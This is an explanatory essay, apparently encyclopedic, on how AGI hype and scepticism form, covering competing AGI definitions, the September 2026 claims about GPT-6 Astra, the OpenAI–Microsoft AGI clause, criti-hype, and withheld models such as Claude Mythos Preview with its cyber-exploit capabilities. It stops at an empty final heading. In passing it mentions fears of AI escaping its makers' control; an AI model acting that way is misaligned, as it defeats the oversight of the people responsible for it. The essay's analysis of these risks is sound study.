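# Public hype and scepticism about AGI: how expectations about artificial intelligence form and get corrected

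## What AGI, hype and scepticism mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Several AI companies say they are trying to build it, and researchers, investors, journalists and politicians have argued for years about whether and when it will arrive, and how much it would change. The argument intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI's president and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia both suggested that AGI was here. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither had named a definition or a test.

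Most such claims are about large language models, like the one behind ChatGPT. These programs learn to recognise and produce language from very large amounts of text.

### Definitions of AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on automated arms production, but almost nobody noticed. A few years later, a group of researchers needed a title for a book about machines with broad abilities, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed the same phrase. This history comes from 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. The group wanted a term for the field's original ambition because by then even spam filters were called AI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes the early enthusiasts as outsiders who had kept going through the AI winter of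 the 1990s, a period of reduced funding and interest in AI research.

The glossary of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes AGI as a possible future system that equals or beats humans at all or almost all cognitive tasks, and notes that no precise definition has universal agreement.

Definitions of AGI are easier to compare when applied to the same system. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a good choice because the claims made that month were about it.

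OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". "Autonomous" excludes tools that need a person working alongside them, and "most" excludes systems that excel only at mathematics. Astra can complete tasks of about 12 hours alone with a 50% success rate, but few employers would accept that rate, and Huxiu reports that the task length drops to 70 minutes at 80%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later test in which six models, including Astra's successor, attempted real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. One research organisation is a narrow sample of the economy, so this doesn't prove that Astra fails the charter's definition, but nobody has shown that it meets it.

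OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which leaves out the charter's criteria of autonomy and work. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) reports that a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set the bar at a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. The two companies have since replaced the AGI trigger in their contract with a fixed term, so the profit definition is no longer current. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) dates the charter to 2018 and reports that the company's newest statement of principles puts less weight on AGI.

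*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, drawn from the psychology of intelligence testing. It calls a system AGI if it can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper scores ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. The paper predates Astra, but Huxiu observes that Astra discards the notations it invents for a task and can't build on them in the next one, which looks like the same gap. A zero for long-term memory storage would cap Astra's score at 90%.

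ARC Prize, a foundation that runs benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing systems), defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. ARC Prize still doesn't call this AGI, because the games test only a few of the skills its definition covers. It is also unclear what "efficiently" should include. The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the whole internet first. Astra learns faster than most people if only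 its moves inside the game count, but far more slowly if its training counts too.

The boldest case that AGI already exists appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all of the University of California San Diego, argued that current language models qualify. As Johnson explains in the university's own account, they hold that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like way of working or superhuman ability, because we call individual humans intelligent even though they lack most of these. It requires only breadth across many domains and real competence within them. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, the second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest is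 revolutionary discoveries, which they don't require because hardly any human makes them. Language models had already met the lower two tiers, so by this standard Astra is AGI and so were several models before it.

Chen and colleagues treat speed, efficiency and profitability as things intelligence may produce, which rules out the charter's test. They disagree less with Hendrycks and colleagues, since both groups use an individual person as the standard. They seem to disagree mainly about whether strength in some abilities can make up for the absence of another. A person with severe amnesia would also lose the points for memory storage, and few of us would say that such a person lacks general intelligence, though we might well hesitate to hire them. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* piece, treats human-level intelligence as a mix of related abilities, so that AI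 has it in one sense and not in another. That seems to me only partly right, because people can still say which ability they mean.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that AGI has arrived against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, passed only where the definition counts task performance. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so others need to repeat the exercise, but Astra's case comes out much the same way. Aguilera Briones also suggests that the dispute may last because calling something intelligent praises it as well as describing it, and better evidence about machines does not settle what deserves the praise.

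### What counts as hype

In ordinary speech, hype means exaggeration, but media researchers need something they can count. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) defines hype as rising media attention combined with a language of revolutions, breakthroughs and superlatives. The rise is relative, so a topic with 50 articles a year can qualify if it had far fewer before. If the total volume is also large, the paper calls it "massive-scale hype".

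Neither condition depends on whether the claims are true. News of a vaccine that ended a pandemic could easily satisfy both. For "hype" to work as a criticism, it needs a further condition, that the claims go beyond the evidence offered for them. If the evidence supports the claims, the excitement is justified, however loud it gets. A researcher who quietly publishes a wrong forecast has made a mistake but hasn't hyped anything. Hype also differs from lying, because people can hype claims they believe.

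Hype doesn't require a false statement. After Astra's launch, a comparison spread widely that showed Astra scoring 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 7.8%. Both scores are accurate, but Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that they came from different harnesses, the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. Constantin's own outlet, The Next Web, had also printed the comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%. That is still an eightfold improvement, so much of the excitement was justified and the rest was hype.

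### Three kinds of expectation

People who argue about AGI may be discussing different expectations: what AI can do, when it will do it, or how much society will change as a result. Tests give evidence of current ability. We can only forecast dates, and we have to look at firms, jobs and institutions to assess social change.

A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated milestone, and it depends heavily on the milestone. In expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds like almost the same milestone, was 69 years later, in 2116.

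AI's abilities also do not turn directly into social change. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2024), in *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence*, draw on decades of innovation research to argue that economic, social and political factors shape how a technology spreads and what people use it for. Organisations usually have to adapt to it first. Early evidence on jobs is mixed, and benchmark scores could not have predicted it. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which firms that used AI intensively were more likely to add staff, and a finding that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% below the expected level.

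Scepticism is doubt about a specific claim, and doubt about one claim need not extend to others, so the label "AI sceptic" covers people with very different views. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, responded to Astra on the day of its release in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He accepted that the model looked like a genuine advance, but denied that its ARC-AGI score proved AGI and doubted that the world was ready for the risks. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski accept that machines have overtaken people in many fields but still expect gradual change. Hanna and Bender go much further and reject AGI as a meaningful goal.

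### Why expectations matter before they come true

The sociology of expectations is the study of how beliefs about a technology's future affect what people do now. Its researchers call expectations "performative", meaning that they have effects whether or not they prove accurate. Suppose a laboratory promises AGI within a few years. Investors who believe it fund computers and staff, rivals who fear being left behind raise money too, students choose their subjects accordingly, and officials start writing strategies. All of this can happen even if the promise later fails, although the money may also make success more likely.

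Hanna and Bender connect AGI promises to Stargate, the data-centre initiative announced at the White House in January 2025. At the announcement, the investor Masayoshi Son said AGI was coming "very, very soon". They think such promises also contributed to a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the US House of Representatives passed that year. Hanna and Bender are committed critics, and there were surely other motives in both cases, but the promises were made publicly and are documented.

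Low expectations also have effects. Ben Goertzel, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that anyone who talked about building thinking machines in the 1990s was taken for "a nutcase", which probably hurt their careers. Sometimes a forecast is written into a commitment. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first. The charter's typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years, so OpenAI would have to act on a forecast, before any AGI existed.

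### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known picture of how expectations change is a graph from the consultancy Gartner that plots expectations of a technology over time. After a breakthrough, they climb steeply to a "peak of inflated expectations", then plunge into a "trough of disillusionment". They recover slowly as people learn what the technology is good for, and level off at a "plateau of productivity".

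Researchers have criticised the curve as a folk theory, a rule of thumb that people share because it feels right. Vicsek and colleagues summarise studies in which technologies went through several rounds of hype and disappointment, or attracted optimistic and pessimistic stories at the same time. Excited language and media attention did not always rise together.

AI fits the curve badly. Vicsek and colleagues counted articles on AI in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Coverage was minimal until 2015, peaked in 2019 and then declined. In the early 2020s a few commentators wondered whether another AI winter was beginning. Then OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and coverage surged in 2023. Someone who trusted the curve in 2021 would have expected a trough and a slow recovery. The surge could be explained by treating generative AI as a new technology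 with its own curve, but if the starting point can move after the fact, the curve will fit almost any history. The curve also doesn't account for technologies that fall into the trough and stay there.

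## How companies and researchers make promises about AGI

A company that wants to build AGI needs money years before it has AGI to sell, so it has to raise it on a promise. Researchers have done the same on a smaller scale. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni recall in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) that John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College.

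### The promise-requirement cycle

In his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*, the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described how promises like these turn into obligations. Other researchers call the pattern the promise-requirement cycle. It begins when somebody claims that a technology could do something valuable. If the claim attracts enough attention, funders, firms and officials start treating the promised ability as something that somebody ought to develop. They give the developers money and time to work without having to show a finished product, and expect results in return. The developers then have to deliver, or explain the delay and make new promises, which restarts the cycle.

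OpenAI's charter promised AGI that would benefit everyone, and by January 2025 the promise had reached the White House with the announcement of Stargate. Investment followed, and Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) notes in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that OpenAI had raised the largest single funding round of any private technology company. According to the Australian magazine Information Age, by September 2026 OpenAI was valued at more than $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

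Protection is harder to see from outside, but the history of "computer use", in which a model operates ordinary software through the screen as a person would, gives some idea of it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he had been thinking about this since he started at the company in 2015. Few investors would have waited that long for a single software feature, so the larger promise of AGI probably gave OpenAI the time.

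Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI "to continue to raise funds successfully". That is an outsider's guess about investors, and OpenAI had already raised a great deal of money without declaring that it had achieved AGI. There are clearer signs that the company is making new promises. Shortly before the Astra launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast and said that his colleagues talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence", meaning AI that goes beyond human abilities. OpenAI was already describing its next goal while people still disagreed about whether it had reached AGI. Altman's phrase may also fairly describe how progress looks inside a laboratory, where every model is a bit better than the one before.

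A company can also ease the pressure by dropping the term "AGI" for a while. In April 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, expected AGI "within three to five years". Fortune (2025) reported that by August Schmidt was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI, and Altman had called AGI "not a super-useful term". Astra came a year later, and Brockman said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the end of the press briefing.

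### What a vague term does for the speaker

Polysemy, where one word has several related meanings, is common and mostly harmless. LaCroix and colleagues call it strategic when a speaker benefits from conveying more than one meaning and can deny at least one of them. In one version, which they call "glosslighting", the speaker gives a familiar word a narrow technical definition, lets the audience hear the familiar meaning, and falls back on the technical one if anybody objects. For instance, "hallucination" suggests a mind that perceives things, but to an engineer it means an erroneous output.

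Companies and researchers both do this. A 2022 paper popularised chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. LaCroix and colleagues point out that the paper left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", but its title states that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Someone who sees only the title takes away the stronger claim, and the authors can refer critics to the caveat.

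AGI only partly fits the account given by LaCroix and colleagues, who do not analyse the term themselves. Glosslighting requires a narrow definition to fall back on, and AGI has no definition that everyone accepts. A speaker under pressure can only leave the term vague and let listeners choose a meaning. In a footnote, the paper distinguishes strategic polysemy from "empty signifiers", words whose meaning has become so indeterminate that people with different aims can unite behind them. AGI often looks more like an empty signifier.

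Brockman's launch-day post about the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is a better example of glosslighting. He wrote that "arc-agi-3 is now saturated", meaning that scores had reached the top of the scale. The benchmark is a set of games, and the claim held for only one of the two harnesses in which Astra had played them. A reader who had never heard of the test could easily have taken the post as news about AGI.

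Belsunces Gonçalves distinguishes ordinary hype from "deep hype" by how long each can last. Ordinary hype creates a short window in which people feel they must act before the opportunity closes. Deep hype promises a transformation of civilisation at some undefined point in the future, so hardly anyone can check the promise now, and the window stays open. Several uncertainties help keep it open, including what AGI is, what it will be for and when it will come. If AGI fails to appear, its promoters can say the date was always uncertain, and if a system disappoints people, they can say that perhaps it wasn't AGI. Failure is harder to recover from when a technology is narrowly defined, and Belsunces Gonçalves gives insulin as an example. Venture capital suits deep hype because its investors already fund companies with no immediate profit in the hope of enormous growth.

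The theory has two weaknesses. First, many promises about AGI carry dates. Schmidt's range ends in 2030, and Altman and Masayoshi Son have also predicted AGI by then. Those forecasts will soon be checkable if someone defines what would count as AGI. Second, a promise isn't hype just because it concerns the distant future. Climate scientists make projections for 2100, but their models also imply temperatures for the next few years, so a bad model's errors show up early. A distant promise should worry us when it has no such checkpoints along the way.

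Neither theory provides a way to distinguish liars from honest enthusiasts. LaCroix and colleagues accept this limit. They use "strategic" to refer to foreseeable effects and the incentives behind them, and they allow that a speaker may sincerely believe one reading of a word while profiting from the others. Belsunces Gonçalves goes further and treats hype as something people use deliberately, but a study of public statements can't establish what the speakers privately believed.

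To show that a speaker is sincere but mistaken, we need evidence of both sincerity and error. The facts can contradict a claim only if its meaning is fixed, so nobody can show that a vague claim is mistaken, even if the speaker believes it. Sincerity shows mainly in conduct. A sincere speaker tells colleagues the same thing as the public, keeps the same definition when a result is unwelcome, admits that earlier forecasts failed, and makes decisions that would harm their own interests if the belief were false. Internal messages would be the best evidence of sincerity, but outsiders seldom see them.

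### The declarations of September 2026

Brockman made statements of varying strength about AGI at a briefing on 3 September 2026. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI ("I think we're there") but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, noted that the company was not officially calling Astra AGI.

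Because Brockman gave no definition, journalists supplied their own. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) used OpenAI's phrase about systems generally smarter than humans. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quoted the charter. Forlini recalled a much harder test, in which AGI does all economically valuable work, not just most of it, at least as well as people. Readers of the three outlets learned on the same day that AGI might have arrived, but each outlet defined it differently.

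LaCroix and colleagues use a distinction from the philosophy of language between what a speaker conveys and what the speaker is officially committed to. Brockman conveyed that OpenAI had built AGI, but he was officially committed only to the view that it was reasonable to feel that it had.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was much less guarded. On 6 September he replied on X to OpenAI's announcement, writing "AGI has arrived" and congratulating the team. He did not define AGI, though Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026), a news agency report, describes it as AI that can match or surpass people at any intellectual task. The rest of Huang's post was mostly about hardware. He wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and ended with "400K GPUs coming online next". Nvidia sells GPUs, the processors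 on which most AI models run.

It was his second such declaration of the year. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, Huang had pointed in March to the popularity of OpenClaw, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for a user), and said an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. On an earnings call in late August, he called AGI a senseless milestone and said it had already arrived for certain tasks. He also told investors that AI was already doing profitable work and that more computing power would increase the profits.

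These statements are hard to reconcile. If AGI arrived in March, it could not arrive again with Astra in September unless the term had changed its meaning. "AGI for certain tasks" is even odder, since the G stands for "general". The claim about the billion-dollar company is more concrete, because we would recognise an AI running one.

The most common objection was that Huang was advertising. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* makes this objection in its headline, and TechSpot agrees. Nvidia has an interest in the claim whether or not it is true, which is a reason to ask for independent evidence but not to conclude that Astra falls short. TechRadar also exaggerated a little when its summary had Huang "saying we need to get 400K of them online", since he had written that they were coming online next.

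The two academics Information Age consulted raised objections that don't depend on anyone's motives. Walsh said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and would eat his hat if nobody could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". That test is stricter than the charter's standard. Walsh also didn't name the tasks, so his prediction would be hard to disprove.

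Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised the definitions of AGI. She argued that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that "smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans or at which tasks. She concluded that Astra had not reached AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her premise seems right, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that we can't tell whether Astra is AGI.

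There is a little evidence that Brockman was sincere. He told reporters that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment but that it had come in pieces, which is an admission that his earlier forecast was wrong. He has also spent eleven years at a company built around the idea of AGI. There is less evidence about Huang. Between March and September, he changed the evidence he cited and how he used the term, while the case for buying more chips stayed the same. That looks suspicious, but he may still be sincere, since salesmen often believe in what they sell.

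### AGI in the OpenAI and Microsoft contract

OpenAI and Microsoft had a strong reason to settle what AGI meant, because for several years large sums depended on it. Under their original agreement, OpenAI's board had sole authority to declare that AGI had arrived. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main backers, could then have kept using the models it already had but risked losing access to any that OpenAI developed later.

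Reaching the leaked profit threshold of $100 billion could also end Microsoft's access. Profit is an odd measure of intelligence, since a brilliant system that its owner gave away would fail the test and a mediocre one with a monopoly might pass. It makes more sense as a contract term, because accountants can estimate profits and a figure so far above what OpenAI was earning made it less likely that Microsoft would lose access early.

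In October 2025 OpenAI announced that, under a revised agreement with Microsoft, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 and would now include models built after AGI. The declaration still mattered, because Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted only until AGI arrived. With billions of dollars at stake, the panel would have had to rule on whether AGI had arrived, a question that divides the field.

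On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. On 27 April they amended the agreement again. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noticed that phrase and concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone, and Brockman confirmed in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger.

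OpenAI (2026) described the April amendment as a way to gain flexibility and certainty. This is plausible because, although a vague word is useful in a speech, both parties to a contract need to know what they will owe and when. OpenAI and Microsoft had tried a board's judgement, a profit figure and a panel of experts before settling on calendar dates and a cap.

This history affects how seriously to take the September declarations. If OpenAI had formally declared AGI in early 2026, the matter would have gone to the panel, and the panel's agreement would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity. By September the same declaration would have changed nothing between the two companies, so it was easy to make. But for years OpenAI could have declared AGI, which might have freed it from obligations to Microsoft, and it didn't. Perhaps its leaders used a stricter standard for AGI while a declaration had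 consequences, or they may just have expected Microsoft to sue.

### The case for the companies

A reasonable defence of grand promises, which the companies seldom spell out, is that they help secure resources before results are known. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas to train Astra, and somebody had to commit to the land, electricity and chips well before anyone knew what the model could do. Investors and suppliers will commit more easily if they share an idea of where the work is heading. A precise goal was also hard to give at the start, because in 2015 nobody could have specified today's language models. Belsunces Gonçalves observes that broad promises interest many kinds of people and survive disappointments. The observation is part of a critique, but it could also describe how a society pays for research whose results it can't predict.

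The companies can also point to abilities that did arrive. OpenAI had wanted for years to build AI that could use a computer. Anthropic released a test version of this ability in 2024, and other companies followed. Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer work, and took 47% less time than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. If promises about AGI were only a way of raising money, it would be hard to explain why so much working technology came out of them.

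These successes have limits. Astra failed more than a quarter of the OSWorld tasks, and Forlini describes OpenAI's demonstration to reporters as seamless but staged. Fried adds that it remains to be seen how well Astra handles such work in the real world without critical errors. More importantly, the defence works best for goals specific enough to verify. Anyone can check whether a model can fill in a form or book a tennis court, and a company that had promised those things by a certain year would have got credit for delivering them. OpenAI could keep AGI as its distant aim and still publish a dated list of the abilities it expects along the way.

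## Whether warnings of danger also serve as promotion

AI companies raise money on promises about their technology, yet several of their leaders also warn that it could cause a catastrophe. Critics of the industry think the two are less contradictory than they seem, because a warning that a program could escape its makers' control also implies that the program is extremely capable, which can appeal to investors.

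### Criti-hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and turns them into warnings. According to *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that doesn't work as advertised, such criticism "both needs and feeds the hype". In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects it to a joke by the writer Cory Doctorow about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling to investors. Meta gains if investors believe it can make people buy almost anything, so a critic who warns that Meta controls our minds helps to promote the company.

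The 2024 paper shows how this can lead to bad law, using the example of emotion AI, software that supposedly detects what people feel. If campaigners seek to ban it only at protests, because they fear what it might reveal about a crowd, they endorse the manufacturers' claim that it works. Employers may then be more willing to buy it for job interviews, where the ban would not apply.

Vinsel's word describes outside critics, but companies can issue warnings themselves. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, parodied the companies' message as "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it". According to eNCA's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI*, a news agency report, Kersting thinks the companies have made huge investments that have to pay off, and that their message leaves everyone else dependent on them. A warning can start the promise-requirement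 cycle much as a promise does, because it also presents a future ability as something that somebody will build.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists investment among the things technology companies gain from talk of human extinction, because such talk supports the view that AI will be extremely powerful. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for evidence of this and found none. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was also growing, but they think ChatGPT explains both. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so he has a stake in the question. Their explanation still seems right, because anyone could try ChatGPT, and buyers who can try a product have little need of a frightening description of it. The theory that warnings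 serve as advertising is more plausible for a model that outsiders can't use.

### Sincerity, benefit and truth

A company that sells smoke alarms profits from our fear of fire, but it may also believe that fires are dangerous, and they are. Whether a warning about AI is sincere, whether it benefits the speaker and whether it is true are likewise separate questions. Much of the argument about AI companies goes wrong when somebody shows that a company benefits from a warning and assumes that the warning must therefore be insincere or false.

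The most common reply to the charge of promotion is that the warnings are older than the companies. The mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 how a machine that could improve its own intelligence might rapidly leave humans behind, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded. So the companies did not invent the warnings to sell AI, but they may still repeat them because it helps them. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) uses a similar argument to defend Elon Musk, who gave $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial two years before critics called his warnings a tactic. The donation is some evidence that Musk was sincere, but it is irrelevant that the accusation came later.

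Many people with nothing to sell share the worry. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Company executives signed it, but as Swoboda and colleagues point out, so did academics, politicians and people from civil society. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies today's systems, left Google in 2023 mainly to be free to criticise it. Profit can't explain these warnings. Vinsel could answer that independent critics may have absorbed the industry's claims without noticing. That is possible, but then we have to examine the claims.

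Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge, told the news agency that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work for the firms developing them. That would produce executives who sincerely hold unusually high expectations, whether or not those expectations are accurate.

Warnings can also hurt a company in court. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. If a company has publicly warned about losing control of its models, opposing lawyers can quote the warning, a risk that few advertisements create. Still, such harm is good evidence of sincerity only if the company expected it and it outweighs the benefits of the warning. Outsiders rarely know whether either condition holds.

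### Present harms and regulation

Some critics are concerned less with sales than with how talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. *AGI Hype*, a forum post, considers what this would mean for the industry. If AGI never comes, companies can profit from ordinary AI under loose rules as long as lawmakers concentrate on AGI, whereas a focus on ordinary AI would restrict the products they sell. If AGI does come, nobody can say what happens to their business. A company that thinks only of profit should therefore want politicians to worry about AGI. The post concedes that none of this is evidence about what executives intend.

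Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in which 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more in any case. The experiments were large and preregistered, so they are strong evidence against the idea that worrying more about one kind of risk makes people worry less about another.

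Parliaments and newspapers, however, have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but notes that it does not show how institutions set their agendas and spend their money. A committee that spends a year on superintelligence has a year less for copyright, though it might also write rules on testing and disclosure that help with both issues.

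A related charge is that companies ask for regulation that their smaller rivals can't afford. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has asked for regulation more persistently than most. According to Lawfare, he repeatedly stresses that the rules should spare small companies that are not working on the most advanced systems. This answers part of the charge, but it doesn't help a competitor that does work on those systems and would have to adopt procedures that Anthropic already follows.

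### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text, but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. The press wrote about an AI that was too dangerous to release, and some researchers complained that OpenAI was attracting publicity for results they couldn't check.

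OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. That August, two young computer scientists from Brown University also published their own replica of the full model, so withholding the original no longer achieved much. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. No wave of machine-written fake news traceable to GPT-2 followed.

The warning was therefore too strong for this model, although OpenAI had described the harm as a risk, not a certainty. OpenAI did benefit from the attention. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company that July, but nobody has shown that the warning influenced the investment. OpenAI's conduct looks fairly sincere, because it named specific dangers, looked for signs of them and released the model when none appeared. It also staged the releases over nine months, which a pure publicity stunt would not have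 required.

### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. On 7 April 2026 his company, Anthropic, announced Claude Mythos Preview and likewise withheld it from the public. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that defenders needed a head start. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, along with up to $100 million in usage credits.

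Sceptics saw Anthropic's warnings about its Mythos model as partly promotional. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes one who thought the company was "planting seeds in the hype garden" and objected that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. Wiblin was "50/50" on the question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, after his own organisation had published an alarmed video within days of the announcement.

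Some outsiders could evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the British government's testers found the model more capable than earlier ones, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. For *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI collected all the public evidence it could find. The review separates two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw in a program, and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it.

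For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic designed one of the four benchmarks that contributed most to the jump, but the AI Security Institute designed another. According to the review, some sceptics had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks on which both models were close to the maximum.

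The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked software tool, had already run other AI tools over their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms overall and is better at identifying which flaws matter.

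Anthropic claimed a leap in both skills, but the public evidence clearly supports only the leap in exploits. So the rest of the announcement had some hype in it, in the sense of claims that go beyond the evidence. Ignoring warnings from speakers who stand to gain from them would have worked tolerably well for GPT-2, but here it would have meant missing a real change in what attackers could do.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

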